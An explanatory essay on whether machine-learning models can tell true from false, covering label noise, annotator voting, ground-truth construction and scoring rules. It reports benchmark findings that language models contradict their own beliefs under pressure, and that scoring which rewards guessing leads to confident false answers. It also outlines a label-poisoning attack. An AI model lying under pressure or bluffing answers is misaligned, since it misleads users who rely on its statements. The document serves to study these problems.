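# Whether machine learning systems can tell true from false, and what training a model to judge truth would require

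## What a learning algorithm is given, and what it would mean for it to judge truth

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its best-known products are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People rely on these models to judge whether a news story is accurate, whether two drugs are safe together, or whether a proof holds. But people disagree about whether the models can tell true claims from false ones or only repeat what they have been told. Because a learning algorithm fits the data and goal its developers give it, some conclude that it can only learn its teachers' opinions. Evaluating that conclusion requires knowing exactly what the algorithm is given and what "true" means here.

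### Examples, labels and objectives

The simplest case is supervised learning, in which each example pairs an input with the output that the developers want. Suppose they want a program that sorts claims into true and false. They hire an annotator, a person who marks examples, and the annotator marks these five:

| Claim | Annotator's label | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia. | true | true |
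| Spiders are insects. | false | false |
| The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. | true | false |
| Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level. | true | true |
| Mercury is the largest planet in the solar system. | false | false |

The first two columns are the training data. Each entry in the second column is a label, meaning the answer that the model learns to reproduce for that example. The third column is for the reader, and the algorithm never receives it.

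The model itself is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a claim, it returns a probability for each possible label. The objective is the quantity that training pushes down (a loss) or up (a reward). A common loss for this kind of task is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label, averaged over the examples:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(label | claim)

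The loss on a row is 0.105 if the model gives the label 90%, 0.693 if it gives it 50%, and 2.303 if it gives it 10%. The algorithm works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the average loss, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Because the formula includes the label but has no term for the Great Wall itself, a model that puts 90% on the label in every row has an average loss of 0.105, while one that puts 90% on the correct answer in every row has an average loss of 0.54.

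A model could bring the loss close to zero by memorising the five rows, but developers want it to generalise, which means giving good outputs on inputs that were not among the examples. To measure this, they hold back some of the marked claims during training and then count the model's errors on them. Practitioners often call the held-back answers "ground truth", but the phrase only means the answers that a test treats as correct. If the same annotator marked the test claims, a model that has learned the annotator's misconceptions gets credit for them on the test as well as in training.

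### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large function built from layers of simple connected units, whose parameters are the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers make one. The longest is pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers gather text from across the internet and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. The loss can be the same as in the table above, with the next token in place of the annotator's mark. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the tokens to be predicted. If a web page reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training treats "Canberra" as the right continuation, and it treats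 "Sydney" the same way on a page whose author confused the two cities.

The result, a base model, continues text. If a user types a question, it may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. The later stages, called post-training, train it to answer. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good replies.

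The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, describes how the scores can come from human ratings. The model writes several answers to one request, and annotators rank them. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation. Both methods reward the answers raters prefer, so truth affects training only as far as raters notice it and care about it.

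In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can provide the score instead. A program compares the final number with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The teacher doesn't have to be a person at any of these stages. Developers also fine-tune a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model (distillation), and they generate training examples by algorithm. So "the teachers' opinions" must include the outputs of other models and any mistakes in them.

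Predicting text took up about five-sixths of the training time for the larger version of Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released all the data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model, which has 32 billion parameters, was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and another 100 billion weighted towards long documents. These three stages of text prediction took about 47 days. Fine-tuning, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning took about nine more.

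A model can get much better at problems whose answers a program can check while getting slightly worse at recalling scattered facts, so "getting things right" should not be treated as one ability. The Olmo 3.1 version that reasons step by step solves 96.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 49.2% for its predecessor, Olmo 2. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions about particular people, places and works, it scores 30.9%, compared with 37.2% for Olmo 2. Much else changed between the two models, so these scores cannot show the effect of any single training stage.

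### True, believed, labelled true, truthful, honest

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, whether someone believes it depends on that person's state of mind, and whether it is labelled true depends on which box an annotator ticked. These properties are easy to confuse, but they can all differ. The claim about the Great Wall is false, although the annotator labelled it true and presumably believed it. A tired annotator may also tick a box that doesn't match their own belief.

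*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it states what is the case, and honest if it states what is most probable according to the speaker's own picture of the world.

A short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, *The Wall*, separates the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells it. Pablo Ibbieta is a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, and his guards want to know where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins. To mislead the guards he sends them to the cemetery, and there, as it happens, they find Gris. Ibbieta's answer was truthful and dishonest. Had he told the guards what he believed, the answer would have been honest and false. (Philosophers who write about lying often use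 "truthful" for "sincere", and the encyclopedia accordingly calls Ibbieta's true statement untruthful. Here the word always means that the statement is true.)

An honest answer can be wrong for more than one reason, as Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats their call on an occasion when they are mistaken. Nobody could have done better with the same information, but more evidence would help him. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but he thinks they have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. He already has all the information he needs, and would do better if he understood where it came from.

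Tests of language models have found the same separation. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on about 1,500 propositions. It asked each model about each proposition several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. It also gave the model a task that pressured it to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for someone whom the facts would embarrass. The benchmark measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the reference answer, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases; in the rest, it contradicted its neutral answer, evaded, or had no stable answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Newer models have since replaced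 all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still useful because an ordinary test of factual knowledge would have shown only the gain in accuracy.

Whether language models have beliefs is contentious. Some philosophers identify a belief with an internal representation, others with a pattern of behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues note that no theory is generally accepted. This is also a practical problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, avoids the question of belief by counting falsehoods as AI "lies" if something actively selects for them, regardless of what happens inside the system.

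Ren and colleagues use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to answer differently. This is good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has weighed whether an answer is true from one that has only absorbed a label. A model that had thoroughly learned its annotators' misconceptions would repeat them consistently under neutral questioning, so they would count as its beliefs.

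### What "true" means here

A claim is true if it fits how things are. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true because Canberra is the capital of Australia, regardless of what anyone says. This is the ordinary sense of the word and the starting point of the correspondence theory, one of several theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) surveys. In coherence theories, a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. The pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce tied truth to what would remain settled at the end of prolonged inquiry. Deflationists think it is a mistake to look for any deeper nature of truth, a view covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997).

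The question about machine learning does not depend on which theory of truth is right. It requires only that a claim can be labelled true and still be false. Correspondence theorists and deflationists readily accept this. A coherence theorist can accept it too, because one annotator's verdict may conflict with the wider system of beliefs, and so can Peirce, because today's label may not survive further inquiry. It would be impossible only if truth were whatever the annotators say, and none of these theories defines truth that way. Claims of taste, and perhaps of morals, are harder, because people disagree about whether there is any fact for a label to get wrong. The examples here are claims about which there plainly is a fact.

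*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) also asks what helps a language model's outputs get things right, while leaving open what truth consists in. One example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce it from a calibrated instrument, with logs and reference standards that would expose an error. A model trained on text alone can produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. Either sentence would be true if the sample contained 3.2 mg of lead, but only the laboratory has a way to detect a wrong figure.

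A model can be right about a claim without judging whether it is true. If a model copied a flawless annotator, it would be right about every claim the annotator had labeled, but we couldn't tell from its score whether it could have judged those claims alone. We learn more from cases like the Great Wall, where the label and the fact disagree. A model that judges truth would mark that claim false despite its label, because something in its data, or some check on its answers, carries information about the Moon's distance and the Wall's width. It remains to ask whether training on labels and objectives can ever produce such a model, or only one that repeats its teachers' opinions, and, if it can, what developers would have to supply.

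## Why a model trained on labels learns the labellers' verdicts

Baseball illustrates the argument that a model can only repeat its teachers' opinions. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls a strike if the ball passed through a set zone over home plate, and a ball if it did not. Suppose a developer trains a model on videos of pitches, each labelled with the umpire's call. Naila Dharani, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan use this example in an essay for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. They point out that the model will predict how an umpire would call a pitch. That is different from predicting whether the ball really crossed the zone, which the labels don't record.

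The same reasoning applies to fake news, according to the essay. A developer who wants to detect it needs stories labelled "real" and "fake", and somebody has to decide which is which, so the result is a detector of "what humans perceive to be fake news". The public could supply the labels, but they are the people the detector is supposed to help. Labelling stories by how often they appear online would let anyone with enough automated accounts make a story "real". Professional fact-checkers are more careful, but the essay treats their verdicts as judgements too. When someone slowed down a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi to make her speech sound slurred, fact-checkers compared it with footage at normal speed, but in the essay's view the label "fake" still recorded their judgement.

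Labels like these can be useful. A pitcher may care more about what the umpire will call than about where the ball went, and a newsroom could train a model on its reporters' verdicts to help decide which stories to check first.

Training makes a model predict its labels, and the labels record what people judged, so the model predicts what people would judge. Whether it can still be right where its labellers were wrong depends on what kind of mistakes they make. Some people wrongly infer from the same premises that it never can. Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months working inside AI teams, comes close to this view in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where he writes that algorithms mostly "retrieve what has already been supplied and defined".

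### What minimising the loss produces

Let x be a claim as the model receives it. Let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let Ỹ be 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if the label is "false". Among all the examples that the model cannot tell apart from x, some fraction q have the label "true", so q = P(Ỹ=1|x). If the model gives the label "true" a probability p, its expected loss on these examples is

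L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. The model therefore minimizes its expected loss by outputting P(Ỹ=1|x), the probability that the claim is labelled "true", rather than P(Y=1|x), the probability that it is true. If 70% of the labels on some type of claim are "true", the best output is 70%, regardless of how many of those claims are true. This proves the first premise for the ideal case of a model that can fit any pattern and has unlimited examples.

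How much harm this does depends on how the labels relate to the facts. Suppose a labeller knows the answers but ticks the wrong box with probability η (the Greek letter eta), regardless of the claim. The label "true" can then come about in two ways: the claim is true and the labeller ticked the right box, or it is false and the labeller slipped. Adding the two gives

P(Ỹ=1|x) = (1 − η) P(Y=1|x) + η (1 − P(Y=1|x)) = (1 − 2η) P(Y=1|x) + η

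Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the verdict:

P(Ỹ=1|x) − ½ = (1 − 2η) (P(Y=1|x) − ½)

As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the two differences have the same sign. A claim that is more likely true than false is therefore also more likely to be labelled "true", and a model that predicts labels still gives the right verdict, though its probabilities are closer to 50% than they should be. If labellers err 10% of the time, the model gives 90% to a claim that is certainly true and 10% to one that is certainly false. A developer who knows η can correct for this. At η = ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ a claim that is more likely true is more likely to be labelled "false".

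*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the matching result for whole models, which goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird (1988). A model that is wrong about a fraction R of cases disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. A model with fewer real errors therefore disagrees with fewer labels on average, so a developer can pick the better of two models without any label that is certain to be correct.

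When labellers make mistakes, a developer needs more examples. In the guarantee that Diochnos proves, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the labellers' error rate. Compared with the same formula at η = 0, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many examples if the error rate is 10%, 6.25 times as many at 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

People make more mistakes on hard claims than on easy ones, but the calculation above applies to each sort of claim separately. The model still learns the right verdicts if correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every sort of claim. It fails on any sort where most labels are wrong, even if such claims are rare.

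Diochnos shows how few labels an attacker would need to change to exploit this. In the example, the learner gives a single verdict to each group of similar cases, and the attacker changes just over half of the labels in only a few chosen groups. The learner then gets those groups entirely wrong. To make it misjudge 10% of cases, the attacker has to change only slightly more than 5% of the labels. A popular misconception can cause the same kind of error without an attacker. If 60% of labellers believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model that fits their labels will give that claim a probability of 60% and mark it true.

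### Random and systematic errors in a thousand claims

Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 claims. The first judges every claim correctly. The second accepts 50 popular myths and judges the other 950 claims correctly. The developer cannot check the answers against the facts directly, and has to choose between the models by comparing their answers with labels.

In one version, the labellers know every answer but mislabel 10% of the claims at random, so 100 labels are wrong. The first model matches the 900 correct labels. The second matches about 860 labels, roughly 855 on the 950 claims it gets right and about 5 on the myths, where a labeller happened to make the same error. In the other version, the labellers make no random errors but sincerely believe all 50 myths.

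| | Agreement with labels containing 100 random slips | Agreement with labels accepting 50 myths | Claims it is really right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the myths | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Model with the myths | about 86% | 100% | 95% |

The second version has only half as many wrong labels, but they do more harm because the worse model now scores higher on the test. Training on labels like these also favours the worse model, since the model that judges the myths true has the lower loss. Collecting more labels from the same people would only repeat the same mistakes.

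The developer would also get no warning of the shared myths, because a model that is wrong about all 50 scores 100% against the labels. When the errors are random slips, even a perfect model scores only about 90% on new claims, because the slips can't be predicted from the claims, and the missing 10% suggests that something is wrong with the labels.

Most real labels contain both kinds of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement, like a survey answer or a blood pressure reading, and split its error into three parts:

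error = difficulty of the item + lasting tendencies of the labeller + passing slips

They illustrate the parts of labelling error with examples from fact-checking. An ambiguous claim such as "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" can lead different labellers to make the same mistake. A labeller without medical training may mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false every time it comes up. A tired labeller may tick the wrong box despite knowing that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is.

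Asking the same labeller again can catch a passing slip. Asking different labellers can correct a mistake that one person makes for lack of medical knowledge, if the others have that knowledge. Neither helps with a claim that misleads nearly everyone.

### What a majority vote can repair

Suppose that five labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, so that one person's error does not make another's more likely. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

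10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

The vote is right 94.2% of the time, although no voter is right more than 80% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

Shared errors reduce or eliminate this gain. If all five labellers make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each labeller alone. Suppose instead that every labeller is wrong about the same 10% of claims and that their other mistakes are independent. Each labeller is still 80% accurate, but the majority of five is right only 89% of the time, and adding more labellers could not raise it above 90%.

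In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the size of this effect when the labellers are language models, which many developers now use in place of people. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

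Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, since in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

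Even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of the people had agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes, so the low figure is not fully explained by ambiguous pairs whose "wrong" answers may be reasonable readings. Kohli found a similar figure, 1.99, when models picked the better of two answers. Human labellers overlapped less. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. People's errors are therefore also far from independent, but a developer who replaces people with models may get less information even if the models provide more votes.

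### Estimating who is reliable without an answer key

A majority vote counts every labeller equally. It would be better to give more weight to the reliable ones, but finding out who is reliable seems to require the correct answers, which are what the developer lacks. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records, where several doctors may note down different things about one patient. Their method estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together:

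1. Make a first guess at the true answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and work out how often each labeller gives each answer when the truth is "true" and when it is "false". Work out as well how common true claims are.
3. Use these rates to calculate a new probability that each claim is true.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

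Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a worked example of the third step. Put in terms of claims, suppose that 20% of all claims are true, and that the method has arrived at these rates for three labellers:

| Labeller | Marks a true claim "true" | Marks a false claim "true" | Answer on this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | true |
| B | 65% | 30% | true |
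| C | 90% | 20% | false |

To find the probability that this claim is true, the method multiplies the starting probability by the chance that each labeller would give the answer they gave:

- if the claim is true: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- if the claim is false: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The first number is 11% of the total, so the claim is probably false, although two of the three labellers marked it true. This is because labellers A and B often mark false claims as true, while C rarely marks a true claim as false. The method can even learn from labellers who are usually wrong, as long as they are consistently wrong. A labeller who ignores the claim and ticks "true" 90% of the time has no effect on the result, because the same factor appears in both lines and cancels.

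Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on a real task, deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence from online workers, for 45 words with roughly 1,000 sentences each. For 42 of the words, 80% of the inferred answers had a probability above 99%. Each answer cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for an earlier set that trained students had labelled. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that several mediocre labellers together can provide at least as much information as one expert.

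All of this depends on multiplying the chances in the third step, which is correct only if, once the true answer is fixed, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. According to Su's review, most related methods make the same assumption. When the assumption is false, the method counts one shared mistake as several separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose four labellers believe the 50 myths in the earlier example and a fifth does not. The majority vote marks the myths as true. Measured against that vote, the four believers make no errors and the fifth is wrong on 5% of claims, so in the next round the Dawid–Skene method gives the only well-informed labeller less weight than the others. In Kohli's experiment, where the judges' errors overlapped heavily, the method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain majority vote.

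The method also needs most labellers to be better than chance, because it would fit the same labels equally well if "true" and "false" were swapped and every labeller's error rates were reversed to match. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that if too many labellers give deliberately wrong answers, the method cannot separate the truth from the lies. Agreement between labellers is also poor evidence of accuracy, since two people who always gave the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions would agree perfectly.

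### The decisions behind a ground truth

Systematic errors can come from the labellers' beliefs, but also from the many decisions made before anyone applies a label. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, list the main ones: what to observe, where and when; which features to record; who defines the categories; and who assigns them. A different decision at any point gives a different "ground truth" for the same task.

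One example is a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into 5 broader ones, a new model reached 92% on the same images. The higher figure doesn't show that the second model understood the terrain better. Whether 5 types are enough depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to know.

Another example is a well-known mushroom dataset that researchers have used for decades to test learning algorithms. Its creator took the data from a field guide and labelled the mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous", putting those of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. That is a sensible precaution for people who eat wild mushrooms, but some of the labels may be wrong, and later users can't tell which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. A model that correctly identified one of them as edible would be marked wrong.

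Högberg and colleagues conclude that every ground truth is a human construction and not an objective truth. Their examples support this as a claim about datasets, but don't show that the facts are constructed too, since whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on how it is labelled.

Even the wording of the question can change the labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four made-up sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a list of dogs allowed in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features, such as a short skirt or a high sugar content. For each set of rules, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments and had 20 people label each one in each of two ways. One group said only which features were present, and the researchers then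 applied the rule themselves. The other group read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

People were less willing to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the feature the rule banned, although logically the two procedures should give the same result. The share of labellers whose answers implied a violation differed between the groups by about 10 percentage points on average for clothes and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of meals. It remained when the group describing features was told what the descriptions were for. The researchers suggest that people see a wrong description as a harmless mistake but worry that a wrong accusation could hurt someone.

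The difference carried over to models. Those trained on the descriptions predicted too many violations and were less accurate when measured against people's direct judgements about the rule. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise, or from removing 50% to 95% of the training data.

This experiment shows that the wording of a question can shift careful people's labels in a consistent direction. It does not show that either group was mistaken, because there is no exact length at which a skirt becomes short. Wording could easily affect labels for claims in the same way. People may be readier to mark a statement as inaccurate than as a falsehood that a website should remove, and a model trained on one set of answers would then be wrong about the other in a predictable way.

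A label can also mismeasure its target even when it isn't anyone's opinion. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an algorithm that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. It used records of past spending on each patient to measure how much care they needed. On average, more money is spent on white patients than on Black patients, so the algorithm gave white patients higher scores than equally ill Black patients. This error was also systematic, so averaging over more patients would not have removed it.

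### Where a model can do better than its labellers

The umpire argument correctly identifies what a model trained on labels predicts, but the model can still be more reliable than the people who supplied the labels. An umpire might judge pitches near the edge of the strike zone sometimes too strictly and sometimes too generously. A model trained on thousands of these calls will put the boundary where the umpire calls strikes and balls equally often. If the umpire's mistakes balance out, that boundary is the true edge, and the model will call new pitches more accurately than the umpire does. If the umpire instead regularly calls strikes on pitches that are slightly too wide, the model will learn a zone that is too wide.

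Högberg and colleagues call it a conundrum that developers train and test models on human labels while hoping the models will surpass human ability. The calculations above resolve part of it. A model can surpass its labellers if their errors are random, but a test that uses the same labels won't show that it has. In the example of the thousand claims, the perfect model scored only 90%. To measure its true accuracy, the developer would need more reliable answers for at least a small number of claims.

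Random errors also cancel out only when many labels bear on the same question. Thousands of pitches follow one rule about where the ball has to go, so a mistaken call on one pitch has little effect on the boundary the model learns. Isolated facts don't follow a shared rule, so correct labels on other capital cities do not show that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If the only label on that claim is wrong, the other labels cannot correct it, and the developer needs several independent labellers or another source of information.

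The second premise, that labels record human judgements, is true of many datasets but not all. Su points out that a labeller can be a sensor or a laboratory test as well as a person. A developer could label each pitch with the ball's position as measured by cameras, and the model would then learn to predict that measurement, including any camera errors.

Human judgement enters even into a camera's calls, because people design the cameras and decide where the strike zone begins. The Chicago Booth essay makes a similar point about the Pelosi video. But if any human judgement made a label mere opinion, every scientific result would be opinion too, and the word would no longer separate good evidence from bad. It is more useful to ask whether the label would have been different if the facts had been. The fact-checkers had the footage at normal speed, and if it had matched the video, they would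 have had good reason to call the video genuine. Someone who marks the video as fake out of loyalty to Pelosi would do so whatever the footage showed.

To predict verdicts, a model may also have to learn about the facts behind them. Umpires respond mostly to where the ball goes, so a model cannot predict their calls well without working out the ball's path from the video. A model trained on the calls of an umpire with a wide strike zone might locate a pitch outside the true zone quite accurately and still call it a strike, because the umpire would have.

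## How the scoring rule decides whether a model guesses, abstains or states its confidence

When a model is unsure, it can guess, answer "I don't know", or give an answer and state its confidence as a percentage. Which of these it does depends on how developers score each kind of response. Labels determine only which answers count as right, and developers can change the scoring without changing the labels.

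In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations, and the paper traces them partly to scoring that rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance.

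### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, its expected scores are

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a model with any chance of being right gets a higher expected score by answering. A blind guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If developers use these points as the reward in reinforcement learning, training makes guesses more probable and never rewards "I don't know".

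Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering becomes p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A developer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and answering is worth:

- at 60% confidence: 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60
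- at 75% confidence: 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0
- at 90% confidence: 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60

Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. (The 2025 paper has two slips here. It prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, and in one sentence it has the model abstain when its confidence is above the threshold instead of below. Neither affects the argument.)

The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking of real models. In a revised version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows of this table apply different penalties to the same answers:

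| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining.

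The researchers also tested whether models adjust when told the scoring rule. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four larger models, with and without a note that abstaining earned half a point, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. With the note, the average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models improved without retraining, so they already had some usable information about which of their answers were doubtful. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining from every question.

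A second part of the experiment shows how a developer who compares models by accuracy could reject a useful safeguard. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without the note, this check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score under a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52.

### Scoring a stated probability

A single confidence threshold doesn't suit every user. Someone settling a pub argument can accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking whether two drugs interact cannot. If the model states its confidence, each user can apply their own threshold, but developers then need a scoring rule that rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately.

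The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does this. If a forecaster gives a claim the probability q, the loss is (1 − q)² when the claim turns out true and q² when it turns out false. Take a forecaster who believes that a claim is 70% likely to be true:

- saying 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- saying 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

The forecaster expects to lose less by giving the real figure. This is true of every probability, because if the forecaster believes p and says q, the expected loss is

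p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's choice of q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithmic loss used to train the claim classifier is also proper, which is why the classifier's best output was the actual share of "true" labels.

Rules that look just as reasonable can reward exaggeration. If the loss were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, a forecaster who thought a claim was 70% likely to be true would expect a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 from saying 70%, but only 0.30 from saying 100%.

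Because of the term p(1 − p), the score rewards knowledge as well as honesty. Suppose that 70% of a set of claims are true. A forecaster who says 70% every time is calibrated and loses 0.21 per claim. Another forecaster can sort the claims into two equal groups, one 90% true and the other 50% true, and states those figures as its confidence. This forecaster is also calibrated but loses only (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17 per claim. Calibration alone is therefore a weak standard. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model whose answers are all wrong has no calibration error if it gives each answer 0% confidence.

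### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining leads to false statements before anyone scores an answer, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof links writing valid statements to recognising them.

Let V be the set of valid statements that a model might plausibly produce, and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a quiz in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model takes the quiz indirectly: an item counts as marked "valid" if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

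share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how much the share of statements above the probability threshold differs between the training text and the model's own output. This is a measure of how well calibrated the model's probabilities of writing those statements are, which is different from the calibration of the confidence it states. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two shares differed, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

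A birthday that the training text never mentions illustrates the theorem. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it marks every date "invalid" and misjudges the valid half of the quiz. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Direct calculation gives almost the same figure, since 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

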